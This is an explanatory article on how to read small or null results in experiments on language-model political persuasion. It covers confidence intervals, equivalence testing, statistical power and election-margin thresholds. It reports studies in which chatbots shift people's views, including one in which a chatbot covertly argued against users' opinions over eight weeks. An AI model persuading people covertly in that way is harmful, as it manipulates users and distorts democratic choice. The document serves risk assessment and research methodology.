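# What small and null results in language model persuasion experiments show about risk

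## What do AI persuasion experiments measure, and which results are called small or null?

AI persuasion experiments test whether text from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, changes what people think or do. Researchers randomly assign some participants to read a message written by a model or to talk with one, then compare their answers with those of participants who did neither. Many experiments concern politics, such as support for a policy or a candidate. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) also collects trials on vaccination, shopping, misinformation and charitable giving.

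Interest in these experiments comes from a fear that someone will use language models to sway opinion on a large scale. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which respondents put manipulation of public opinion among the most worrying and most plausible risks. Yet several of the best-known experiments had results that sound reassuring. They found that personal data hardly helped the model, that bigger models persuaded only slightly better than small ones, or that the model did about as well as a human. Some commentators take comfort from this. Felix Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, expects AI's effect on elections to stay limited, partly because personalisation seems to add little. He also thinks that political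 views are hard to shift and that attention is scarce.

He may be right, but "no significant difference" can mean that researchers showed an effect to be small, that their study was too imprecise to tell, or that they measured something other than the risk people worry about. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how the experiments work.

### One experiment, step by step

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment on model size is typical except for its scale. In April and May 2024 they recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, for a final sample of 25,982. Participants gave their age, gender, education and political leanings, answered three questions testing political knowledge, and had to pass an attention check. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of ten policy positions, such as that people should have to work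 to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

The experiment also randomly assigned 75% of participants to read a message from one of 24 language models, 5% to read one from a human writer, and 20% to read nothing. Each message was about 200 words long. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered four questions about the policy on a scale from 0 to 100.

The persuasive effect is the average answer among people who read a message minus the average answer in the control group, who read nothing. If the control group averages 50 and the readers average 56, the effect is 6 scale points. For a model of average size, the measured effect was 5.77 points. Researchers did not ask participants for their views on the policy beforehand. They didn't need to, because random assignment means the groups differ only by chance before anyone reads, so the control group's average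 estimates what the readers would have said without the message. Because the effect is an average, it can be the same whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a lot.

Conversation experiments follow the same plan. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had British adults rate their agreement with political statements, chat with a model for two to ten turns, and then rate the statements again. The average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The effect is still the difference between the treated group and a control group, but the first rating lets researchers adjust for each person's starting view, which makes the estimate more precise. GPT-4o moved people more in conversation (about 9 scale points) than with a fixed message (about 6).

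In some studies the control group also talks to a chatbot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave theirs a non-political topic, so that merely talking to a chatbot could not explain the result. In one of their experiments they also measured behaviour, by recording real donations to a charity. Most researchers measure only attitudes, though, and do so within minutes. Noels and colleagues found few studies that followed up with participants weeks later. They also distinguish studies that measure changes of opinion from those that only ask people how persuasive a message seems, because a high rating does not show that anyone changed their mind.

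### Persuasive compared with what?

Researchers measure the effect of AI persuasion against different baselines. Some compare it with no persuasion. Others compare two AI conditions, such as a large model and a small one, or a message that draws on personal data and one that doesn't. Still others compare AI with human persuaders or with human-made material, such as campaign advertisements.

AI usually persuades people in these experiments, but there are exceptions. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no detectable effect from any of the messages they tested about renewable energy, perhaps because support was already so high that it had little room to rise. Noels and colleagues describe a trial in which neither chatbots nor written statements changed how people said they behaved towards the environment.

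Most of the famous null results come from comparisons between one persuader and another. Hackenburg and Margetts, for example, reported that GPT-4 gained no detectable advantage from microtargeting, which means tailoring a message to a person's demographic, political or psychological attributes. Averaged over their four issues, the tailored messages moved readers by about 5 scale points and the generic ones by about 6. Both kinds of message were persuasive, and the null result refers only to the difference between them. Reading it as evidence that the AI messages had no effect is an easy but serious mistake.

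Not all comparisons of this kind are null. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that they differed in persuasiveness, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. The models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Early systems were no more persuasive than people on average, but the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026 beat crowd workers, professional canvassers and champion debaters in text conversation.

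### How much of a result is luck

Two runs of the same experiment with different participants will give somewhat different results. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. It depends on how much individuals differ from one another, usually measured by the standard deviation (SD), and on how many people take part. With two groups of *n* people each and a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the difference between their averages is roughly *s*√(2/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many people.

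In a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views on universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. In one analysis, they treated a question about a payment of $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot proposal. The chatbot shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point toward the side it argued for, with a standard error of 1.36.

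The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, here about 2.7 points, on each side of the estimate, from −1.6 to 3.7. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The data are consistent with a slight backfire, no effect, or a gain of nearly 4 points. The interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling. The true effect could also lie outside it if the participants differed from ordinary voters, or the chatbot differed from those a campaign would build.

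The p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce an estimate at least this high if the chatbot had no effect. Here it is 0.224, or more than one in five. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is "not significant". The data are consistent with an effect of zero, but also with one of 3.7, and a reader told only that the result is "not significant" won't know that. (Equivalence tests, which can show that an effect is small, and calculations of statistical power address this problem.) Velez and colleagues did find a small significant effect in the same people on a more sensitive measure, an index of three questions. Whether the result for this chatbot is reported as null therefore depends on which outcome is used.

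Sampling error also helps explain why null results are common when researchers compare persuaders. Suppose two messages move readers by 6 and 7 scale points, in an experiment with equal groups and a standard error of 1 for every comparison. Each effect is at least six standard errors from zero, so the experiment would almost certainly detect both. The real difference between the messages is only one standard error, so most experiments of that size would report no significant difference.

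### Points on a scale and shares of voters

A scale point is one point on an attitude scale from 0 to 100. A percentage point is a change of one in the percentage of people who hold a view or take an action, as when support for a proposal rises from 48% to 49% of voters. The two are easy to confuse, but the average attitude score can change while the percentage stays the same, and vice versa.

When average support rises by 5 scale points, the share of voters who change sides can be smaller or much larger than 5%, depending on how many people are near the threshold for voting yes and on who moves. Suppose each of 100 voters will back a proposal if their support for it is above 50. If all of them move from 70 to 75, the average rises by 5 points and no votes change. If all of them move from 48 to 53, the average rises by the same amount and all 100 votes change. If ten of them move from 20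 to 70 and the rest stay put, the average again rises by 5 points, and ten votes change.

Velez and colleagues give their results in several units, so readers can see how the units convert. Besides the covert chatbot, they gave some participants one openly persuasive conversation.

| | Standard deviations | Points on a 1–5 scale | Equivalent on a 0–100 scale | Percentage points of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
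| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 | about 12 | 21 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 0.05 | about 1 | 1 |

The five-point scale is four points long, so 0.49 becomes about 12 in the 0–100 column. In the open conversation, that 12-point difference in average attitude corresponded to a 21-percentage-point difference in the share of people in support. This was partly because the researchers counted neutral answers as votes against, and a small change in attitude could move someone from neutral to support. Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar when they compared AI with human persuaders. In their first experiment, AI's lead in average attitudes was between 4.6 and 8.2 scale points, depending on the group of humans. Yet among people who began as opponents, 48% ended up in support after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with humans.

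In another experiment, scale points and percentage points gave similar numbers. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans chatted with a model that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Candidate preference moved by 2–3 scale points, and stated votes rose by 2.13 percentage points for Harris and 1.41 for Trump. The conversion rate between the two units varies by experiment and can only be calculated from each experiment's data.

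The papers' vocabulary makes this harder, so it helps to check what each number measures before comparing any two. Hackenburg and his various co-authors regularly write "percentage points" when they mean scale points. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two of these studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. They also write that a tenfold increase in a model's computing power adds about 1.6 percentage points of persuasion, but those are scale points. Hackenburg and Margetts write that one message raised support for a position on digital privacy by nearly 50%, which is a relative change. Support rose by between 6 and 8 scale points from a low starting level.

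### Four findings that people read as limited risk

People who find these experiments reassuring rely mostly on four findings. In a study of microtargeting, Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's messages were not detectably more persuasive when tailored to the reader. In a study of model size, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each further increase in size added less persuasiveness, so that the leading models of 2024 were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones.

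Several studies found no detectable difference between AI and human persuaders, and many readers concluded that AI offers nothing a campaign could not already buy. The most recent of the four results comes from the covert chatbot study by Velez and colleagues, which, unlike the others, compared AI persuasion with no persuasion at all. The chatbot's effect and the advantage of larger models were both small but detectable, whereas the microtargeting and human-comparison studies found no detectable difference.

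These findings support a claim of limited risk only if the top of the confidence interval falls below the smallest effect that would matter, and the experiment measured something close to the danger in question. A p-value above 0.05 is not enough. In elections, even a small effect may matter. Advertising moves vote choice by less than a percentage point and campaigns still pay for it, and Velez and colleagues say that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close race.

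## How can a confidence interval show that an effect is small?

Medical statisticians have also dealt with this problem. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they recruited 100. With so few, they had only a 5% chance of a statistically significant result even if one treatment was better by a worthwhile amount. A test at the usual level gives a significant result about 5% of the time when there is no difference, so a non-significant result was almost equally likely whether the treatments were equal or differed by that much. The researchers got a non-significant result and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval included differences in the cure rate of up to 20 percentage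 points.

Many such trials together can mislead as badly as one. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, such as streptokinase, in heart attack patients. Only five of the trials had a significant result. When researchers eventually pooled all 24, they found that the treatment cut deaths by 22%, a benefit doctors had taken a long time to recognize.

The mistake is common outside medicine too. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and in almost all of them the claim rested only on a non-significant result. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) re-examined the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in top journals. Between 36% and 63% of those estimates failed even a lenient test of whether the effect was close to zero.

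### Fix a threshold, then look at the upper bound

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, because every estimate has some sampling error. But an experiment can show that an effect is smaller than a stated size. *Accepting the Null* (Simonsohn, 2015) describes this as drawing a line close to zero and accepting the null only when one is confident that the effect is below the line.

A persuasive effect counts as small only if the upper bound of its confidence interval is below the risk threshold, which is the smallest effect that would matter. Choosing that threshold is a separate and difficult problem. Suppose the threshold for the advantage of tailored messages over generic ones is 1 scale point, and the estimated advantage is 0.1. If the upper bound is 0.9, the advantage is small. If the upper bound is 3, we can't yet tell whether the advantage is small, even though the estimate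 is close to zero.

The threshold has to be set before the result is known, because someone who already knows that the upper bound is 2.6 can always decide that only effects above 3 matter. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains that a very wide margin makes the claim meaningless, that a very narrow one makes it nearly impossible to establish, and that it is unclear how much bias comes from choosing the margin afterwards. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, insists that the limits should be set by experts in the subject, "not by the statistician!" For an election study, those experts are people who know what wins elections. Readers of a published experiment have usually seen the result already, but they can still take their threshold from outside the experiment, such as from past election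 margins.

### The two one-sided tests procedure

Schuirmann worked on the problem of generic drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration. A company that wants to sell a copy of a drug has to show that the copy delivers about as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original. Failing to find a difference is poor evidence of this, because a sloppy study will miss almost any difference. Schuirmann's procedure starts from the assumption that the two drugs differ by an unacceptable amount, and the company has to produce data that contradict it.

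Call the estimated difference *d*, its standard error *SE*, and the margin *M*, so that any true difference between −*M* and *M* counts as negligible. The researcher runs two tests:

1. Suppose the true difference is *M* or more. Reject this if *d* lies more than 1.645 standard errors below *M*.
2. Suppose the true difference is −*M* or less. Reject this if *d* lies more than 1.645 standard errors above −*M*.

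If both tests reject, the researcher concludes that the difference is within the margin. Each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting when the true difference is exactly at the edge of the margin. Since the true difference can't be above *M* and below −*M* at once, at most one rejection can be a mistake, and the overall error rate stays at 5%. The figure 1.645 is for large samples, and small ones need a somewhat larger number.

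An easier way to run both tests is to check the ordinary 90% confidence interval. Both tests reject exactly when the whole interval, from *d* − 1.645 *SE* to *d* + 1.645 *SE*, lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each test has a 5% error rate, and a 90% interval leaves 5% on each side. Rainey (2014), in *Arguing for a Negligible Effect*, recommended 90% intervals to political scientists, who often use a non-significant coefficient to support a prediction of no effect.

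Most questions about risk need only one of these two tests. If the worry is that personal data will make AI messages more persuasive, it doesn't matter whether personal data might make them much less persuasive. The researcher can drop the test against −*M* and check only that *d* + 1.645 *SE* is below the risk threshold. This sum is the one-sided 95% upper bound, which is also the top of the 90% interval. Using only one test also takes fewer participants. For a margin of half a standard deviation and a 90% chance of success when the true effect is zero, Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives a sample size of 70 people per group for the one-sided version, compared with 88 for the two-sided version.

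Papers more often report the 95% interval, whose upper bound is *d* + 1.96 *SE*. This bound is slightly stricter, with an error rate of 2.5%, and can also be used. An effect that passes the stricter check also passes the other one.

Reversing the assumption also shifts the burden of proof. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming there is no effect, and anyone who thinks there is one has to show it. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, argue that in public health and regulation it is often more important to avoid wrongly concluding that there is no difference, and they doubt that many researchers know they can choose the starting assumption. Persuasion risk looks like such a case. A small, noisy experiment shouldn't count as evidence that AI persuasion is safe to ignore, but under the ordinary test it easily does.

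### Four outcomes

Whether or not an estimate differs significantly from zero, the upper bound of its confidence interval may or may not fall below the risk threshold. The invented numbers below show the advantage of a tailored message over a generic one, in scale points, with a risk threshold of 1 point.

| Outcome | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
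| Significant and large | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 to 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Significant but small | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Non-significant and bounded | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.7 to 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Non-significant and inconclusive | 0.1 | 1.5 | −2.8 to 3.0 | 2.6 |

The two non-significant experiments have the same estimate, and a press release would describe both as finding that tailoring made no significant difference. Only the one with a standard error of 0.4 supports a claim of limited risk, because the other is compatible with an advantage more than twice the threshold.

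The significant but small result is good evidence that the advantage is below the threshold, so for judging risk it belongs with the bounded null result, even though it would probably get a headline about the power of personal data.

"Significant and large" in the table means the whole interval lies above 1. Many significant results are less clear. With an estimate of 1.5 and a standard error of 0.6, the interval runs from 0.3 to 2.7, so there is an advantage, but it may or may not be large enough to matter.

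Greater precision alone can move a result from one row to another. Lakens gives an example in which researchers have some participants carry heavy boxes to tire them out, and want to show that this didn't affect their mood. They treat any effect under half a point on the mood scale as negligible. With 15 people per group, the difference in mood is −0.32 and the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the result is inconclusive. With 200 people per group and the same averages, the interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142. The effect is now significantly different from zero but also, just barely, small enough to count as negligible.

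Even after a successful test, Lakens advises, researchers shouldn't write that there was "no effect" or that two groups were "similar", because effects inside the margin remain possible. They should state the margin, as in "We can rule out an advantage above 1 scale point." Readers can then judge for themselves whether an effect smaller than that would matter.

### Recovering an interval from a p-value

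Many papers give an estimate and a p-value but no confidence interval. Altman and Bland (2011) explain how to calculate the interval from those two numbers in *How to obtain the confidence interval from a P value*. The method needs a two-sided p-value, which counts chance estimates at least this far from zero in either direction. This p-value depends only on *z*, the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero, so a reader can calculate *z* from it.

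1. Find *z* from the p-value. The spreadsheet formula NORM.S.INV(1 − p/2) gives it, and Altman and Bland offer the approximation *z* = −0.862 + √(0.743 − 2.404 ln *p*).
2. Divide the estimate by *z*, ignoring any minus sign: *SE* = |*d*|/*z*.
3. The 95% interval is *d* ± 1.96 *SE*.

Their example is a trial of zinc supplements in which 49% of the zinc group recovered within two days, against 32% of the control group, with p = 0.032. The difference is 17 percentage points. The p-value corresponds to a *z* of 2.14, so the standard error is 7.9 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 32.6 points.

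When a paper reports a positive estimate only as "not significant", readers can still work out a minimum for the top of its 95% interval. The interval includes zero because the result is not significant, and it extends equally far on both sides of the estimate, so its top must be at least twice the estimate. A non-significant advantage of 1.5 scale points therefore does not rule out an advantage of 3, whatever the sample size. Altman and Bland similarly warn that using p = 0.05 for a result described only as non-significant gives an interval that is too narrow.

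The full method is least accurate for estimates near zero, which are the ones that matter here. Suppose a paper reports an advantage of 0.1 scale points with p = 0.9, rounded to one decimal place. The unrounded p-value could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, so the top of the 95% interval would be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.2 points. Rounding in the estimate adds more error. In such cases it is much better to calculate the standard error from the group sizes and standard deviations, if the paper gives them.

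The method also fails when a paper reports p-values adjusted for testing several hypotheses. The adjustment makes p-values larger, so a reader who doesn't know about it will recover an interval that is too wide. For example, an estimate of 2 with a raw p-value of 0.04 has an interval from 0.1 to 3.9. Multiplying the p-value by five to adjust for five tests gives 0.20, and the interval recovered from that runs from −1.1 to 5.1.

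Having few clusters causes the opposite error. A cluster is a group of observations that share something, such as all the answers about one policy issue. If researchers treat four issues as the units of their analysis, they have very little information about how much the effect varies, so they have to use a larger multiplier than 1.96. Four issues typically leave three degrees of freedom, which makes the multiplier 3.18. For an estimate of 1 with p = 0.2, the interval then reaches 2.9, but the recovered interval would stop at 2.5. Altman and Bland make much the same point about small samples in general, and consider the method approximately right for about 60 patients or more.

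It is easier to miss that a p-value is one-sided. For example, Velez and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.224 for the vote on basic income in their covert chatbot experiment. A reader has to double it before looking up *z* to get the correct upper end of the interval, 3.7 percentage points. Without the doubling, the upper end would appear to be about 2.7.

### The minimum detectable effect, and what power cannot do afterwards

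Before running an experiment, researchers usually calculate its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that they would have a good chance (by convention 80%) of finding significant. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, this is about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and 80% of experiments will produce a significant estimate if the true effect is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold.

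Rainey (2025), in *A One-Page Primer on Statistical Power*, multiplies the standard error by 2.5 because he has a one-sided test in mind. He suggests that readers do the multiplication themselves and ask whether the result is a small effect. If it isn't, the experiment is underpowered. On the vote question in the covert chatbot experiment, 2.8 standard errors come to 3.8 percentage points, so the researchers would probably have missed a true shift of 1 or 2 points. Rainey quotes a finding by Arel-Bundock and colleagues that only about one in ten tests in political science has 80% power to detect the effects that the literature agrees on.

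A nonsignificant result does not by itself rule out an effect as large as the minimum detectable effect, even though the experiment would probably have detected an effect of that size. In an example from Hoenig and Heisey, the estimate is 2 and the standard error is 1.0255, so the result just misses significance and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. An effect of 4 is inside the interval, so the data do not rule it out, even though the experiment would have had a 97% chance of a significant result if the true effect were 4. Treating the minimum detectable effect as an upper bound uses only the fact that the result was not significant and ignores the estimate, which was well above zero.

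Drug companies used to rely on a version of this argument, declaring two drugs equivalent if the difference between them was non-significant and the study had an estimated 80% power to detect an unacceptable difference. Schuirmann found that this rule can give absurd results. Suppose a difference of 20 units would be unacceptable and the observed difference is 10. In a small study with a standard error of 6, the difference is non-significant and the power is sufficient, so the company may declare the drugs equivalent. If the standard error is 2, the same difference is significant and the company may not declare them equivalent, even though the more precise estimate is much stronger evidence that the true difference is under 20. The two one-sided tests give a sensible answer in both cases.

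A worse habit is to calculate power from the effect the experiment found. Statisticians call this observed power, and some software prints it automatically. Hoenig and Heisey point out that observed power depends only on the p-value. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, it equals 1 − Φ(1.645 − *z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%, and a higher p-value always gives a lower one. The covert chatbot's p-value of 0.224 corresponds to an observed power of about 19%, so calling the experiment inconclusive because of that 19% only restates the p-value.

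This doesn't rule out every power calculation made after the data are in. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that critics of observed power are often taken to have shown more than they did. It is still meaningful to ask afterwards whether a design had a reasonable chance of detecting an effect of 1 point, provided that the 1 point wasn't taken from the result. But the confidence interval is more useful. Rainey's own view is that power stops mattering once the experiment is over, because the interval contains all the relevant information.

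### Why comparing two messages takes so many people

Researchers need an estimate of the outcome's standard deviation to plan the size of an experiment. Rainey's shortcut, which he considers too crude to use unless nothing better is available, is a quarter of the scale's range, or 25 on a scale from 0 to 100. With that figure and two equal groups, researchers need about 270 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a message that moves readers by 6 points compared with no message. They need about 9,800 per group for the same chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two messages, because an effect one-sixth the size requires 36 times as many people.

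This is why even huge experiments can be imprecise about the comparison that people care about. Hackenburg and colleagues' study of model size had 25,982 participants, but if the researchers spread those who read AI messages evenly over the 24 models, each model had only about 800 readers. With a standard deviation of 25, the minimum detectable difference between any two of the models would be about 3.5 scale points. (A trend across all 24 models is a different matter, because it draws on everyone's answers.)

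Showing that a difference is small is just as expensive. Suppose that tailoring adds nothing at all, and that researchers want an 80% chance of getting a one-sided 95% upper bound below 1 scale point. The upper bound is *d* + 1.645 *SE*. Even with a true difference of zero, the estimate *d* will often come out a little above zero by luck, but in 80% of experiments it will be below 0.84 *SE*. So the researchers need 0.84 *SE* + 1.645 *SE* to be no more than 1, which means a standard error of about 0.40. The standard error is 25 × √(2/*n*), and solving for *n* gives

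*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² ≈ 7,700 people per group.

A threshold of half a point requires four times as many people, about 30,900 per group, or nearly 62,000 for a simple comparison of two messages. If the upper end of the ordinary 95% interval had to be below 1 point, the 7,700 per group would rise to about 9,800.

These figures may be too low because they are based on a true difference of exactly zero. If tailoring adds half a point and the threshold is 1, only half a point separates the true effect from the threshold, so the researchers need 30,900 people per group again. Lakens warns against assuming a true effect of zero just because it reduces the required sample size.

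Adjusting for baseline covariates can bring these numbers down a great deal. A baseline covariate is something researchers know about each participant before the experiment, such as age, party or, most usefully, existing opinion on the issue. Adjustment multiplies the standard error by about √(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of the variation in the final answers that the covariates predict. Demographics often predict little, and if *R*² is 0.1, the 7,700 falls only to about 7,000. But Rainey reports that measuring the same opinion before and after the message cuts the standard error by at least 30%, typically by 50% and perhaps by 70%.

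| Reduction in standard error | People per group, threshold of 1 point | People per group, threshold of half a point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,700 | 30,900 |
| 30% | 3,800 | 15,100 |
| 50% | 1,900 | 7,700 |
| 70% | 700 | 2,800 |

A well-designed experiment with a few thousand participants can put a tighter limit on a difference than a much larger one that asks for opinions only after the persuasion attempt. The number of participants alone is therefore a poor guide to how informative a null result is.

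### When one result is significant and another is not

Researchers and readers often see that one message had a significant effect and another didn't, and conclude that the first is more persuasive without comparing the two directly. *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) argues against this inference.

In a blog post, Gelman (2005) gives an example of two independent experiments. Both have a standard error of 10, but one has an estimate of 25, which is clearly significant, and the other has an estimate of 10, which clearly isn't. The difference between the estimates is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it is barely more than one standard error from zero. Two experiments on the same effect could easily produce these results.

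The problem also arises when p-values are far apart. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a p-value of 0.2, which nearly everyone would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which many would call strong evidence. The corresponding estimates are 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would be only about 1.1 times its own standard error. According to *When differences in significance aren't significant differences*, from Statistics Done Wrong, a huge proportion of neuroscience papers make this mistake.

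Suppose a persuasion experiment finds that, compared with the same control group, a tailored message moves readers by 2.5 scale points and a generic message moves them by 1.0, each with a standard error of 1. The tailored message has a significant effect (p = 0.01) and the generic one doesn't (p = 0.32). The difference between the messages is 1.5 points. If the three groups are equally large, this difference also has a standard error of 1, and its 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.5. Because that interval includes zero, the experiment doesn't establish that using personal data makes AI more persuasive, even though only the tailored message had a significant effect.

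The same error can make AI look safer than it is. If both messages had significant effects, someone might conclude that tailoring makes no difference, even though two significant effects can differ greatly in size. In the example, the experiment has not shown that tailoring helps, but it also has not ruled out that tailoring more than doubles the effect of the message. Finding out would take a bigger experiment or a better baseline measure.

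## How small must an effect be to support a claim of limited risk?

An upper bound of 3 scale points supports a claim of limited risk if only effects above 5 matter, but not if an effect of 1 can decide an election. AI persuasion has no agreed risk threshold. One could be based on election margins, ordinary campaigning, costs, or the rules of AI companies and regulators, but these lead to different thresholds.

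### The arithmetic of a close election

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that voters have to receive a message before they can accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, since researchers pay participants to read or chat. To estimate the effect on an election, we have to multiply the experimental effect by the share of voters reached and by the share of the effect that lasts until polling day.

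Suppose a million people vote and candidate A leads candidate B by 505,000 to 495,000, a margin of 1 percentage point. Each voter who switches from A to B narrows the gap by two votes, so about 5,000 switches are enough to flip the result. If B's campaign reaches 20% of voters, or 200,000 people, it has to persuade 2.5% of them to switch. If half of the effect wears off before polling day, the campaign has to persuade 5% at first.

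In general, the effect needed is *m* / (2 × *r* × *k*), where *m* is the margin, *r* is the share of voters reached and *k* is the share of the effect that lasts. For a 1-point race, the effects needed, in percentage points, are:

| Share of voters reached | If the whole effect lasts | If half of it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 1.7 |

A race with a margin of 0.2 points needs only a fifth as much.

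It is reasonable to assume that roughly half of an effect lasts about a month. In an experiment on immigration, Chen and colleagues' chatbot shifted people's views by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 57% of that shift remained after five weeks. On one question, though, support rose by about 13 percentage points and only about 5 points remained. Velez and colleagues ran a side experiment in which a chatbot praised social media, and 60% of the effect remained after three weeks.

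Reach is much harder to guess. The 60% in the table is the share of the treated group in the covert chatbot experiment who had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. Participants were paid to chat at least ten times a week, so reaching 60% of a whole electorate would be extraordinary. (The 1-point effect in that experiment is already an average over the whole treated group, including people who never saw a mention, so multiplying it by 60% would count reach twice.) Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, only 73 (0.9%) had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. At that reach, flipping a 1-point race would take an effect of more than 50 percentage points among the people reached.

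Whether a small effect could change an election depends heavily on how many voters the chatbot reaches. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, a pro-Harris chatbot raised her stated vote by 2.13 percentage points. An effect of that size would flip a 1-point race if the chatbot reached 60% of voters, even if half the effect faded. At 20% reach, it would fall short even if the whole effect lasted. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, give a larger figure from the same experiment, a shift of 3.9 points toward Harris among likely Trump voters, but it can't be used in this calculation because it is in scale points and covers only one side's voters.

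### What campaign researchers already call small

Another way to set a threshold is to ask what ordinary campaigning achieves. Velez and colleagues compare their covert chatbot's effect, about 1 scale point, with the effect of campaign advertisements on how favourably people see a candidate, which researchers also describe as small. The effect of advertising on vote choice is likewise under 1 percentage point. A threshold of about 1 point therefore amounts to asking whether AI can do more than one additional advertisement would. (Coppock's advertising experiments and Kalla and Broockman's field experiments are evidence about how large such effects usually are.)

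The benchmark also has to measure the same kind of outcome in the same kind of setting as the AI result. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, conversations with newer models raised support for a pro-immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points. A real advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for the same policy by 13.5 points in that experiment, so the models were about one and a half times as persuasive. Comparing the models' result with an advertising effect of under 1 point on vote choice would make them look at least twenty times as persuasive as an advertisement.

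### Cost per persuaded voter

Two methods with equal effects can pose different risks if one is cheaper. In the version of their framework published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. Simon (2026) cites these figures in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* as a sign that persuasion is now very cheap, at least in theory.

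Both estimates start from the immigration experiment, which compared the chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher. A month later, each had raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 5 percentage points.

The researchers estimated the cost of traditional persuasion using YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of an effect in a survey experiment would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers chose 1%, which reduces an effect of 5 percentage points to 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 views. Practitioners told them that 1,000 views cost about $50 in the 2024 election, so persuading one voter would cost about $100.

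For chatbots, the researchers assumed that the full 5 points would survive, which means one persuaded voter for every 20 conversations. They then worked out what a conversation costs with three ways of recruiting people. The preprint's figures are:

| Recruitment method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
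| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

A conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as an advertisement view. Chatbots come out cheaper per persuaded voter only because the researchers assumed that chatbots keep 100% of their effect outside the survey while advertisements keep 1%. Advertisements become the cheapest option once they keep a little over 2%, and at the experts' median of 14% they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot estimates. At Google's own figures of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, advertisements would be cheaper than chatbots even if they kept only 1%.

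Chen and colleagues call the 1% conservative. For their purpose it is, because it favours chatbots, which makes it harder to conclude, as they do, that chatbots don't yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods. They also have some reason to treat chatbots and existing methods differently, since a person typing replies must be paying some attention. But they admit that the people they recruited on Prolific may be more willing to engage than other Americans, so the gap between $75 and $100 is a poor guide to the real difference in cost. A "persuaded voter" here is also someone who changed their mind about college tuition, and votes for a candidate may be harder to win.

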